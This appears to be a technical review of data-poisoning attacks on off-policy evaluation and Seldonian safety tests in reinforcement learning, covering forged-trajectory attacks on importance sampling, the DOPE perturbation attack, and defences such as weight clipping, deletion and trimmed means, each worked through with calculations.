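For WIS the formula can be very loose. In the two-meal example, i* is 9 and i_min is 0.25. With 1,500 honest days and one forgery, α′(WIS) is 0.97, almost the whole range of possible returns. That figure assumes a β of 0.25, but honest weights average 1, so an ordinary log has a β of about 1,500. If the weighted average of the honest returns is 0.5, one forgery raises the WIS bound on such a log by only 0.003. For IS the formula is much closer, with an α′(IS) of 0.0061 when the actual rise on an ordinary log would be 0.0058.

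Ozisik and Thomas describe α′ for IS as roughly the WIS value multiplied by i*, and therefore much larger. In this example, α′ is smaller for IS than for WIS, because the IS formula divides the forged weight among all n + k trajectories, while the honest trajectories in the worst-case WIS log have almost no weight to dilute it. With 1,500 honest trajectories and one forgery, α′(IS) exceeds 1 only if i* is above about 1,480.

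A ratio of 2 over 10 steps comes close to that. With i* = 1,024, n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, one forgery gives

α′(IS) = 1,024 × ( 0.0000105 + 0.0006662 ) ≈ 0.69

One false record out of 1,501 can raise the bound by more than two thirds of the range of possible returns. For the guarantee to hold despite such a record, a test with J(πb) = 0.797 would need a pass mark of 1.49, which is higher than the value of any policy.

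Raising the pass mark is not practical for small weights either. In the two-meal example, α′(IS) for 49 forgeries is 0.29. If the current dosing has a value of 0.55, the pass mark becomes 0.84. With the margin of 0.28 added, the IS average would have to reach 1.12, but no policy can have a value above 1.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked what an α of 1 or more could mean when all values lie between 0 and 1. Ozisik and Thomas take such values as a sign that an attacker can break the standard tests completely and make the worst possible policy look like the best.

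### The two experiments

In the grid problem, the agent starts in the top-left cell and has to reach the bottom-right one. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by the time taken.

The diabetes problem simulates one virtual adult patient, using a Python version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The set-up comes from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), in which a diabetologist proposes a distribution over settings of CR and CF, and the algorithm, choosing among 27 distributions, may replace it. Ozisik and Thomas instead place the peak of each triangular distribution at random, with CR between 5 and 50 and CF between 1 and 31. Choosing the peaks is the only action, and the return measures how well the patient's glucose stayed near its best level.

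They compared one pair of policies in each problem and estimated each policy's value by running it 10,000 times. They then generated logs of 1,500 trajectories from πb, added between 0 and 150 copies of the worst forgery, and averaged the lower bound over 750 trials.

| | Grid | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of πb (the pass mark) | 0.797 | 0.218 |
| Value of πe | 0.728 | 0.145 |
| Forgeries needed with IS | 49 | 49 |
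| Forgeries needed with WIS | 1 | 1 |

The bad policy's pass rate jumped from about 0% of trials to about 100% when the average bound crossed the pass mark, although the guarantee permits a pass rate of at most δ. The IS bounds in the plots also become absurdly large, reaching roughly 100 for diabetes and more than 10^29 for the grid.

The evidence covers only one pair of policies per problem and one log size. According to their poster, Ozisik and Thomas picked the policies at random. In practice, candidate selection would choose πe, probably a policy closer to πb. They state that their aim was to show that both tests are extremely fragile, not to measure how much data it takes to break each one. The formulas can be used to work out what would happen with other policies and logs.

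### Why importance sampling failed at 49

The number of forgeries that cancels the Hoeffding margin depends only on δ and the length of the log, not on the grid or the patient. The real values of the policies do matter a little. On a log whose honest average equals J(πe), the bad policy passes once the forged share of the log satisfies

k / (n + k) ≥ [ J(πb) − J(πe) + i* h(n + k) ] / [ i* − J(πe) ]

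When i* is large, the right-hand side is close to h(n + k) and barely depends on the values of the policies. For the grid policies with i* = 1,024 and δ = 0.05, the clean bound is −31.6. It rises to 0.60 with 48 forgeries, still below the pass mark of 0.797, and to 1.25 with 49. With the diabetes values, going from 48 to 49 forgeries raises the bound from 0.04 to 0.69, above the pass mark of 0.218.

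The formula also limits how much attackers gain from longer logs. As the log grows and the margin shrinks towards zero, the share they must forge approaches a floor of about (J(πb) − J(πe)) / (i* − J(πe)). With the grid values, this floor is 0.007% for i* = 1,024 and 3% for i* = 3. With i* = 3, making the log a hundred times longer reduces the share only from 7.1% to 3.4%. Keeping πe close to πb therefore protects a long log much better than a short one.

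### Why weighted importance sampling failed at 1

In WIS, the forgeries compete with the honest trajectories for a share of the total weight. For the bad policy to pass, their share has to reach

k i* / (β + k i*) ≥ [ J(πb) − J(πe) + h(n + k) ] / [ 1 − J(πe) ]

To pass the test, forged data must carry 37% of the total weight for the grid policies and 12% for the diabetes policies. If the honest weights add up to 1,500, a single forged trajectory reaches that share with a weight of about 880 in the grid problem and 209 in the diabetes problem. Ten steps with a ratio of 2 give a weight of 1,024, which is enough for either. The plotted bounds imply far greater weights for the grid and well over 1,000 for diabetes, so one forgery was more than enough in both.

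The attack is even easier when episodes are long. The expected importance weight of a genuine trajectory is 1 only because a few extremely rare trajectories have enormous weights. A log of 1,500 genuine trajectories will usually contain none of these, so its weights add up to much less than 1,500, and a forged trajectory needs less weight to outweigh them.

Adding honest trajectories to the log protects WIS more than IS. For WIS, the total weight the attacker must add grows in proportion to n, while for IS the number of forgeries grows only with the square root of n. With the grid values, i* = 1,024 and 150,000 honest trajectories, the attacker needs 53 forgeries for WIS and 486 for IS. WIS is still the easier target at this size, but IS requires about 9 times as many forgeries instead of 49 times.

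### Why 49 does not make importance sampling safer

Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding from their results that IS is less sensitive than WIS. They argue that WIS estimates a policy's value more accurately, so its clean bound is close to the true value and a small change is enough to reverse the decision. For the grid policies, the clean WIS bound would be about 0.70, only 0.10 below the pass mark. The clean IS bound is −31.6 with i* = 1,024, and even lower with the weights in their experiment.

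An IS test this far from its pass mark rejects good policies as well as bad ones. To approve an improvement of 0.069, the size of the difference between the grid policies, its margin must shrink to 0.069, which takes about 330 million honest trajectories when i* = 1,024. An attacker can then defeat the test by forging about 44,500 trajectories, or one for every 7,400 honest ones. The test is therefore useful to honest users only when the dataset is so large that a tiny proportion of forged trajectories can defeat it.

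Wide margins are a problem even without an attacker. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) lists very loose confidence bounds among the weaknesses of importance sampling when the two policies are very different. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) observe that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations instead.

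Those tighter alternatives are easier to defeat. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well as the range, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that the mean square of the importance weights is at most i*. For the grid values with i* = 1,024, a Bernstein margin based on this bound is 2.8 instead of 32.4, so an attacker needs only 5 forgeries instead of 49.

A test based on a normal approximation is even weaker. In a log of N trajectories, if i* is far larger than N, k forgeries bring the average to about k i* / N and its standard error to about √k i* / N. A 95% lower bound subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the average, so it becomes positive and very large once k exceeds 1.645 √k. Three forgeries are enough, whether the log has a thousand trajectories or a million. The figure of 49 therefore comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality, not from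 any resistance to forgery in importance sampling itself.

For policies closer together, the order of the two methods reverses. The next table uses the grid values, 1,500 honest trajectories and δ = 0.05, and assumes the honest averages equal J(πe) and the honest weights sum to 1,500.

| i* | Clean IS bound | Forgeries needed with IS | Forgeries needed with WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 114 | 282 |
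| 9 | 0.44 | 66 | 97 |
| 58 | −1.09 | 51 | 16 |
| 1,024 | −31.6 | 49 | 1 |

An attacker needs the same number of forgeries to defeat either method when i* is about 15. Below that, WIS is harder to defeat, because each forgery carries too little weight to change the result much and the attacker has to outweigh a large part of the honest log. The clean WIS bound is 0.70 in every row, so WIS would also approve good policies sooner, but without a proof that its error rate stays below δ.

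WIS is more accurate, but the number of trajectories it needs to reduce its mean squared error by a constant can grow as 2 to the power of the episode length. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) prove this in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. When episodes are long, neither method gives a reliable estimate from a log of ordinary size, even without forged trajectories.

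The user can partly control i* by choosing πe. Ozisik and Thomas suggest that someone with two candidate policies might prefer the one with the lower α′. The mixtures that Thomas and colleagues use in candidate selection have a similar effect. Mixing the old and new policies equally reduces a ratio of 2 to 1.5, which lowers i* from 1,024 to 58 over 10 steps. This raises the number of forgeries the attacker needs from 1 to 16 against WIS, but only from 49 to 51 against IS.

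A search that predicts each candidate's IS bound also tends to avoid policies with a large i*, because their wide margins make them look certain to fail. An attacker who can write to the candidate-selection data can work against this by planting the same forged trajectories there. These give high returns to actions that πb seldom takes, which pushes the search to move πe towards those actions and away from πb.

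## Small changes to recorded data that distort the estimated value of a policy

An attacker who cannot add trajectories to a log may still be able to shift some of its measurements. DOPE, an attack of this kind that Lobo and colleagues presented in 2022, targets the estimated value of a policy, not the lower bound that a Seldonian safety test calculates from that estimate.

### How the attack chooses what to change

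Let xᵢ be the part of transition i that the attacker can change, such as the recorded state, and dᵢ the shift. Most evaluation methods fit something to the log before they estimate a value, so let θ be the fitted parameters and V(θ, x) the estimate. The attacker's problem is to

choose d₁, …, dₙ to maximise V(θ′, x + d) − V(θ, x)

where θ′ is the best fit to the altered data x + d, no shift is larger than ε, and only a set share of the shifts differ from zero. The problem has two levels because every choice of shifts requires a new fit.

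An attacker cannot solve this problem exactly for a log of realistic size. The number of ways to choose 5% of 25,000 transitions has more than 2,100 digits. Even after the transitions are chosen, finding the best shifts is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

DOPE uses an approximation based on the influence of each record, which is the rate at which the estimate changes as the record changes. For small shifts, the total change is roughly the sum of each influence times its shift, I₁·d₁ + … + Iₙ·dₙ. The attacker can then work out the best shift for each record separately. The influence has two parts:

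Iᵢ = ∂V/∂xᵢ − (∂V/∂θ) H⁻¹ (∂²L/∂θ∂xᵢ)

L is the loss that the fit minimises, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to θ. The first part is the record's direct effect on the estimate. The other part is its effect through the fitted parameters, which the attacker can calculate without refitting.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the solution to the approximate problem. The attacker ranks the records by a score, alters those with the highest scores, and shifts each as far as the limit allows. The score and the direction depend on how the limit measures a shift:

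| Limit applies to | Best shift | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each measurement separately | Move every measurement by ε in the direction that helps | Sum of the absolute influences |
| Straight-line distance | Move by ε along the influence vector | Length of the influence vector |
| Total of the absolute changes | Move only the most influential measurement, by ε | Largest absolute influence |

The printed theorem leaves out the absolute value in the last case, but the proof depends on it. Finally, the attacker scales the shifts down if the full shifts overshoot. An exact solution would do at least as much damage, so the errors that Lobo and colleagues measured are lower bounds on the worst case.

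In an invented example, an analyst has records of three patients, who all received the dose that πe would give. The analyst predicts a patient's return as w times a measurement x, chooses w by least squares, and wants to estimate the value for a patient with x = 2.

| Record | x | Return | Influence on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.067 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.156 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.178 |

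The fit gives w = 0.3 and an estimated value of 0.6. An attacker who may change two records by up to 0.2 each picks records 2 and 3 and lowers x in both, because their influence is negative. The approximation predicts a new estimate of 0.667, and refitting w gives 0.674. If the attacker instead lowers x in record 3 and raises it in record 2, the changes nearly cancel, as random shifts tend to, and the estimate is 0.599.

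### The estimators under attack

Lobo and colleagues attacked five estimators:

| Estimator | Method | Fitted to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) | Fits a function q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and following πe afterwards | Value function |
| WIS | Averages the returns, weighted by whole-trajectory importance weights | πb |
| Per-decision IS (PDIS) | Weights each reward by the probability ratios up to that step, then divides by the number of trajectories | πb |
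| Consistent weighted per-decision IS (CPDIS) | Uses the same weights but divides by their sum at each step | πb |
| Weighted doubly robust (WDR) | Starts from fitted values and corrects them with normalised importance weights | Both |

BRM chooses q so that q(s, a) is as close as possible to r + γq(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action πe would take there. The value at each step depends on the value at the next, so errors accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.98 and 50 steps, as in the HIV experiment below, an error of 0.01 in every step's predicted reward causes a total error of 0.32 in the value of the starting state.

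### Poisoning the estimate of the behaviour policy

WIS, PDIS and CPDIS use no fitted value function, but in these experiments the analyst estimates πb from the log. Analysts sometimes do this even when they know πb. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating πb from the same data often gives a lower mean squared error than using the true πb. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) proves that this helps in large samples but can add significant bias when samples are small and episodes are long.

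When an analyst estimates πb from the data, an attacker can change the weights of genuine trajectories. Suppose the analyst divides glucose readings at 70 mg/dL and counts the doses on each side. High doses make up 20 of the 100 doses above the line and 2 of the 100 below it. The new policy πe gives a high dose with probability 0.6 in both cases, so a high dose at a reading of 71 has a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the attacker changes that reading to 69 and leaves the correct dose and outcome as recorded, the analyst counts 3 high doses out of 101 below the line, and the ratio rises to 0.6/0.0297, or about 20.

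Such errors multiply over an episode. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the resulting error in the IS estimate by a quantity that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the estimated probability of every recorded action is 5% too low, the weight of a 50-step trajectory is 13 times too large, and that of a 150-step trajectory is about 2,200 times too large. An error that inflates all the weights equally cancels out in WIS but not in PDIS, which divides by the number of trajectories.

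A false state also changes the numerator of the weight, because the analyst uses the recorded state to calculate πe's probability. If πe is deterministic and would not take the recorded action in the false state, the weight of the whole trajectory falls to zero. Storing πb's probabilities at the time of each decision doesn't prevent this.

### What the experiments found

Lobo and colleagues used simulations of chemotherapy, HIV treatment, Mountain Car, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and a continuous gridworld. In each, they trained a deterministic evaluation policy πe. The behaviour policy πb followed πe but took a random action 5% of the time, or 10% for HIV. They chose such similar policies to make the estimators hard to attack. They used linear value functions and estimated πb with logistic regression, raising probabilities below 0.01 to 0.01. The attacker changed only the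 recorded states.

The table gives a 95% confidence interval over ten runs for the size of the error, as a percentage of the estimate on clean data.

| Problem | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole | 0 | 0.02–0.05 | 4–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
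| Mountain Car | 0.05–0.07 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | 0.02–0.03 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many records the attacker changed. It gives the corrupted fraction for these results as 1.0, which would mean every record, but its introduction says corrupting 3–5% of the states produced errors of more than 340% for HIV and 100% for Mountain Car. A separate HIV run with 5% corruption gave a BRM error of 334%, so 5% is probably the right figure for the table too. The paper also says corrupting "0.05%" of the data is enough for a significant error, but this almost certainly means a fraction of 0.05, or 5%, because the runs it describes there went from 0 to 10% in steps of two percentage points.

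The HIV and gridworld results come from attacks that aimed to lower the estimate, while the other three attacks aimed to raise it. The HIV result shows how an attacker could get a good policy rejected, but it is only indirect evidence about whether they could get a bad one approved.

Several of the errors near 100% look like the effect of most weights falling to nearly zero. That would explain why PDIS lost almost its entire estimate in the gridworld. In the standard version of Mountain Car, every step earns a reward of −1, so near-zero weights would raise a negative PDIS estimate to about zero, which is also a change of about 100%. WIS averages the negative returns, so it can't reach zero this way. Its error of exactly 100% may instead be a numerical failure that occurs when all the weights become too small to compute with. Lobo and colleagues do not explain it. An analyst would probably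 notice a value of zero for Mountain Car, or a Cartpole estimate millions of times too large.

No estimator was the most resistant in every problem. WIS and CPDIS were the most resistant in most of them, and Lobo and colleagues suggest that dividing by the sum of the weights reduces each record's influence. But in Mountain Car, WIS and CPDIS did badly, while the BRM and WDR estimates barely changed. More randomness in πb made some estimators easier to attack. When Lobo and colleagues increased the share of random actions in HIV from 5% to 25%, the BRM error rose from 334% to 427% and the WDR error from 118% to 1,489%, while the WIS error stayed near zero.

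### How small the changes were

The attacker could shift each state by up to 0.5σ, where σ is the root-mean-square distance between two randomly chosen states in the log. For a single normally distributed measurement, this limit is about 0.7 standard deviations. The experiments limited the sum of the absolute changes, and under that kind of limit DOPE puts the whole shift on one measurement. With six independent measurements of equal spread, the attacker could move one by about 3.5 standard deviations. The HIV simulation has six measurements per state, so some of the changes behind the largest errors may have been easy to notice.

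Standard anomaly detectors had trouble finding the altered records. On the cancer data altered to attack WDR, the detector Isolation Forest flagged all the altered records but also 26% of the genuine ones. With 5% of the log altered, an analyst using it would have to discard about 30% of the log to remove the altered records. Local Outlier Factor, another detector, flagged only 2% of the altered records. Neither uses medical knowledge, which might expose a measurement that is possible in general but implausible for a particular patient.

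An attack that tried to make the model fit the data badly, instead of biasing the estimate, caused no significant error, and neither did random changes. Lobo and colleagues also tested an attack that picked records at random but shifted them in the most damaging direction. In the cancer and HIV problems, it did almost as much harm as the full attack, perhaps because all the records there have similar influence. An attacker who can't choose which records to alter may therefore still be dangerous.

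The choice of records mattered more when Qiu and colleagues attacked policy learning. Damaging shifts to randomly chosen records reduced CQL's score on the walking robot from 3,718 to 2,129, while concentrating on influential records reduced it to 929. The full attack, which also divides the total amount of change among the records according to their influence, reduced it to 681. Under a second setting of the limits, however, the full attack did slightly less damage, with a score of 924 compared with 859 for concentrating on influential records alone.

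### Why WIS resists these shifts but not a forged trajectory

Lobo and colleagues' DOPE attack changed the WIS estimate by less than 1% in four of the five problems, whereas one forged trajectory was enough to defeat the WIS test in Ozisik and Thomas's experiments. A forged trajectory can contain a made-up high return. DOPE leaves the rewards unchanged, so the WIS estimate is still a weighted average of returns that really occurred, and changing the weights has little effect if those returns are similar.

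The two sets of experiments also use different policies. Ozisik and Thomas's policies allowed weights of well over 1,000. In the gridworld of Lobo and colleagues, πb takes πe's action with a probability of about 0.975, so the largest true weight over 50 steps is about 3.5. One forged trajectory with this weight would carry 0.7% of the total weight in a log of 500 trajectories, and could raise the WIS estimate by at most 0.7% of the range of possible returns. If the analyst knew πb, WIS would therefore have withstood one forgery in this gridworld as well.

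Estimating πb makes WIS more vulnerable because it lets the attacker change the weights of genuine trajectories. Raising small probabilities to 0.01 limits the ratio at each step to 100, but two steps at that limit give a weight of 10,000.

The low errors also don't prove that WIS is safe against small shifts. DOPE looks for records with large influence, but the probabilities of a nearly deterministic πe hardly change until a state crosses a boundary where πe switches actions. The approximation can therefore miss a shift that would cut a trajectory's weight to zero. An attacker who looked for these boundaries could remove trajectories with poor returns from the estimate. In the first four days of the two-meal example, cutting the weight of day 4 to zero raises the WIS estimate from 0.593 to 0.738.

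An error matters more when the estimate is close to the threshold for accepting the policy. To pass the WIS test, the estimates for Ozisik and Thomas's bad policies would have to rise by about 14% in the grid and 72% in the diabetes problem. The 0.7% error in the cancer problem would change neither decision, but an upward error as large as BRM's in the HIV problem would change both.

### Influence as a check on the estimate

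Influence can also help an analyst check an evaluation. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the change in the estimate when the analyst removes a record, or a whole trajectory in the case of importance sampling. If removing a record changes the estimate by more than a set share, a domain expert checks whether the record is representative. If it isn't, the analyst can remove it, reject the evaluation, or limit the conclusions to starting states whose estimates don't depend on that record. Gottesman and colleagues tried this with clinicians on intensive-care data about low blood pressure.

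In the two-meal example, removing day 5 changes the IS estimate by three quarters and the WIS estimate by about a quarter, so the method would flag it. It would also flag a single forged trajectory with a large weight. Several copies of a forgery are harder to detect because removing one leaves the rest in place. With 49 copies in the grid problem and i* = 1,024, removing one changes the IS estimate by only 2%. DOPE is also hard to detect this way because it spreads the damage over many records. In the HIV log, 5% corruption means 2,500 transitions, far too many for a clinician to review one by one.

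### Later work on attacks and robust estimators

Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, study an attacker who corrupts rewards while a program runs a policy to evaluate it. The program uses temporal difference learning, which updates its value estimates after every step and needs no importance weights in this setting. At each step, the attacker has a small chance of replacing the reward with any number. Maity and Mitra prove that, however small this chance is, the attacker can make the estimates converge to any chosen values.

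An attacker who changes only a few recorded rewards must make them extreme to distort the estimated value of a policy substantially. To raise an average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 by corrupting one reward in a thousand, the attacker has to enter false rewards of about 400. If the software rejects rewards outside the range from 0 to 1, the same attacker can change the average by at most 0.001. Maity and Mitra's robust method limits the error however extreme the false rewards are, but they also prove that no method can eliminate the error when rewards are noisy.

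*Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) requires every fake reward to lie within the valid range and measures an attack by the number of fake records it needs. The attack targets a bandit learner, which starts from an offline log and repeatedly chooses among fixed options. The attacker wants to influence those choices, not a value estimate.

Most estimators described as robust are designed for problems other than data poisoning. Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, divide the trajectories into blocks, estimate the policy's value on each, and take the median. When rewards had occasional extreme values, this method was 1.5 to 30 times as accurate as the standard ones. It may not help against DOPE, because an attacker who can alter 5% of the transitions can alter some in every block. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation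 and Learning* (2025) proposes an estimator for noisy rewards and inaccurate estimates of πb's probabilities. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calculate how high or low a policy's value could be if the environment changed by a limited amount after data collection. They assume that the log accurately records the original environment.

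## Defending the safety test: clipped weights and robust bounds

A forged trajectory can do more damage when its importance weight is larger, so Ozisik and Thomas propose Panacea, a defence that caps the weights. It works only if the user can say how many forged trajectories the log might contain. The alternatives are to discard the most influential records, use an average that tolerates outliers, or check the log against evidence the attacker cannot alter.

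### How Panacea sets the cap

The user supplies k, an upper limit on the number of forged trajectories, and α, the largest rise in the lower bound that the user will tolerate. Panacea calculates a cap c from these, cuts every weight above c down to c, and runs the usual safety test with c in place of i*. For IS, the cap is

c = α / [ h(n) − h(n + k) + k / (n + k) ]

where h is again the Hoeffding margin for b = 1. This is the formula for α′(IS), solved for the weight.

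With n = 1,500, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the denominator is 0.000677 for one forgery, so c is about 148. For 49 forgeries, the denominator is 0.0321 and c is about 3.1. The cap c decreases as the user guards against more forgeries and increases with the α they tolerate. If the user picks an α above the α′ of the unprotected test, c is larger than i* and Panacea clips nothing.

Panacea clips every weight above c without trying to find out which trajectories are false. With IS, this keeps the original guarantee on clean data because clipping can only lower the expected estimate, as is also true of the threshold that Thomas and colleagues put on weighted returns. However, they choose their threshold from part of the data, which an attacker might have altered, while Panacea's cap for IS depends only on the size of the log and the user's settings.

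A NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked what happens if the attacker knows that the user runs Panacea. According to the paper, the best attack stays the same, because the bound still rises with the weight and the return of a forgery. But knowing c helps the attacker, because under Panacea a forgery with a weight of 3.1 does as much harm as one with a weight of 1,024, and a believable trajectory is much easier to make with the lower weight.

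### Results with importance sampling

Ozisik and Thomas repeated their grid and diabetes experiments with Panacea, giving it the true number of forgeries each time. The table shows how many forgeries it took for the average bound to reach J(πb). The "calculated" columns come from the formulas, with the honest average set to J(πe) and the reduction from clipping ignored.

| α | Diabetes, reported | Diabetes, calculated | Grid, reported | Grid, calculated |
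|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none up to 150 | never | none up to 150 | never |
| 0.5 | 59 | 58 | 68 | 61 |
| 1 | 53 | 53 | 55 | 54 |
| 5 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| No Panacea | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

The largest disagreement, 68 against 61, shows the effect of clipping on the grid. With 68 forgeries and α = 0.5, the cap is about 11, and the reported figure implies that the cap lowered the expected estimate for πe from 0.728 to about 0.69.

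At α = 0.5 and above, Panacea increases the number of forgeries the attacker needs by at most 19. This doesn't contradict α-security, which compares the bound with a raised pass mark of J(πb) + α, because the experiments used the ordinary pass mark. But the raised mark is no use at these settings. On the grid with α = 0.5, it would be 1.297, which no policy can reach.

At α = 0.1 the defence held, and the formulas suggest that it would have held against any number of forgeries. The average bound peaks at about 0.20 for diabetes and 0.73 for the grid, below the pass marks of 0.218 and 0.797. But this result depends on how much worse πe is than πb, which was about 0.07 in both problems. A diabetes policy only 0.03 worse would have passed with 82 forgeries, even with Panacea given the correct k and an α of 0.1.

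### What the cap costs an honest user

Clipping lowers the estimated return most for policies that take actions πb seldom takes. Suppose that in the two-meal example the average return is 0.4 on days with two low doses, 0.8 on days with one of each, and 0.95 on days with two high doses. The old policy then has an expected return of 0.55, as before, and the new one has 0.79. Days with two high doses have a weight of 9 and contribute 0.34 of the 0.79. Capping the weight at 3.1 reduces their contribution to 0.12 and the expected estimate to 0.57.

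The cap also narrows the margin, from 0.284 to 0.098 in a log of 1,500 days, but not by enough to make up for the loss here, and the average bound drops from 0.51 to 0.47. When i* is 1,024, the margin without a cap is 32 and nothing can pass the test, so a cap is the only chance of a useful result.

Another reviewer wondered whether Panacea could be practical, because the cap must fall as k rises. In this example, guarding against 150 forgeries with α = 0.1 requires a cap of 1.08, and the expected estimate for a policy with a value of 0.79 is then 0.38.

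### Weighted importance sampling with a cap

For WIS, the published formula for the cap is

c = i_min × ( α − h(n) + h(n + k) ) / [ k × ( 1 − α + h(n) − h(n + k) ) ]

With α at 0.5 or below, this cutoff is always less than i_min, the smallest weight a genuine trajectory can have, so Panacea clips every weight in the log to the same value. (Trajectories that πe could never produce would keep a weight of zero, but neither the two-meal example nor the diabetes problem has any.) Since WIS divides by the sum of the weights, equal weights cancel, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the logged returns, which doesn't depend on the evaluation policy.

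This explains the reported results well. If the unforged part of the log averages J(πb), a plain average passes the test once k/(n + k) × (1 − J(πb)) reaches h(n + k), which takes 62 forgeries for diabetes and 253 for the grid. Ozisik and Thomas report that Panacea failed on diabetes at 65 forgeries, at both α = 0.01 and α = 0.5, and did not fail on the grid with up to 150, the most tested. A logged average of 0.2165 instead of 0.218 would account for the difference between 62 and 65. At α = 1, one forgery was enough for diabetes, where the cap for a single forgery is about 95,000 times i_min, probably higher than any weight in that problem.

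The rise from 1 forgery to 65 is real, but the test no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. On a clean log, the bound is the average logged return minus 0.0316, whatever the new policy is. It reaches J(πb) only if the average logged return exceeds J(πb) by at least 0.0316, which has a probability of at most δ, so an excellent new policy has the same small chance of approval as a terrible one.

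The formula also fails to keep the rise in the bound below α. It assumes that the honest trajectory with the smallest weight keeps its weight of i_min, but Panacea cuts that weight to c as well. In the diabetes problem, the clean bound would be about 0.185, and 65 forgeries raised it to 0.218, an increase of 0.033 when the user had allowed 0.01. In the worst possible log, where only one honest trajectory has nonzero weight, k forgeries hold k/(k + 1) of the total weight whatever the cap is. The stated limit is therefore reliable only if α is at least 0.5 with one forgery, or 0.98 with 49.

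### Choosing k and α

Panacea's guarantee no longer holds if the log contains more forged trajectories than the user stated. In the diabetes test with IS, if the user states k = 10 and α = 0.1, the cap is about 15. An attacker can then get the bad policy approved by adding 57 trajectories, only eight more than it would take without Panacea.

Ozisik and Thomas suggest choosing α based on how far apart good and bad policies usually are in the field. The example of the policy that was 0.03 worse supports this advice. At the ordinary pass mark, α has to be small compared with the smallest loss in value that the user cares about. A user who wants protection against any loss has to raise the pass mark by α, and will then reject more good policies.

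### Removing the most influential records

A user who is willing to specify k does not need α. The user can delete the k largest weighted returns from the log and calculate the IS bound from the rest. If the attacker added at most k trajectories, the genuine ones are all still in the log, and their average can't be lower than the average left after deleting the k largest terms. The new bound is therefore never above the bound from the genuine trajectories alone, so it exceeds J(πe) with probability at most δ. The strongest forged trajectories also have the largest weighted returns, so deleting them undoes the attack exactly.

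*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) describes the stronger attacker that is standard in robust statistics, who inspects the data and then replaces a fraction of it with arbitrary values. Such an attacker may have deleted days with a return of zero. The user can allow for this by dividing the remaining sum by the full number of records, which counts each missing record as zero.

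The next table compares the methods on a clean log of 15,000 days in the two-meal example, for a user who wants protection against 150 forgeries, or 1%.

| Method | Expected estimate | Margin | Bound | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.790 | 0.090 | 0.700 | 0.550 | Approves |
| Raise the pass mark by α′(IS) | 0.790 | 0.090 | 0.700 | 0.640 | Approves |
| Panacea, α = 0.05, raised pass mark | 0.639 | 0.050 | 0.589 | 0.600 | Rejects |
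| Delete the 150 largest terms | 0.712 | 0.090 | 0.621 | 0.550 | Approves |

Here i* is only 9, and clipping does more harm than good. Deletion also fails when episodes are long. When πb picks one of two actions at random and πe is deterministic, a ten-step trajectory has a weight of 1,024 if every action matches πe and zero otherwise. A log of 1,500 trajectories contains one or two matching ones on average, so deleting two usually leaves none with which to evaluate πe.

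### Trimmed means

Statisticians have long used the trimmed mean, which drops a set number of the smallest and largest values and averages the rest. A forged value then enters the average only if it lies within the normal range. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) proves that a version of the trimmed mean does about as well as any estimator can when an adversary has corrupted some of the data and extreme values are common even in the rest. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove the same for the simple version, up to a constant factor. They drop as many values from each end as the attacker may have corrupted, plus ln(4/δ) rounded up. For 49 forgeries and δ = 0.05, that is 54 values from each end.

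If the variance is finite, the error due to corruption is at most a constant times σ√η, where σ is the standard deviation and η the contamination rate. In the two-meal example σ is about 1.66, so with η = 3.2% the error is at most 0.30 times this constant. Oliveira and colleagues don't specify the constant, so their theorem shows how the bound grows with σ and η but doesn't give a number that a safety test could subtract.

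Some recent versions trim far more. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) use the trimmed mean inside Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state. The second uses half the data to set a lower and an upper cut-off, then moves any values in the other half that fall outside them to the nearest cut-off and averages that half. The fraction it cuts at each end is 8η + 24 ln(4/δ)/M for M data points. With 49 forgeries among 1,549 records and δ = 0.05, this is 32%, so nearly two thirds of the values it averages are moved to a cut-off. With the same M and δ, the fraction exceeds one half when η is above about 5.4%, and the method can't run.

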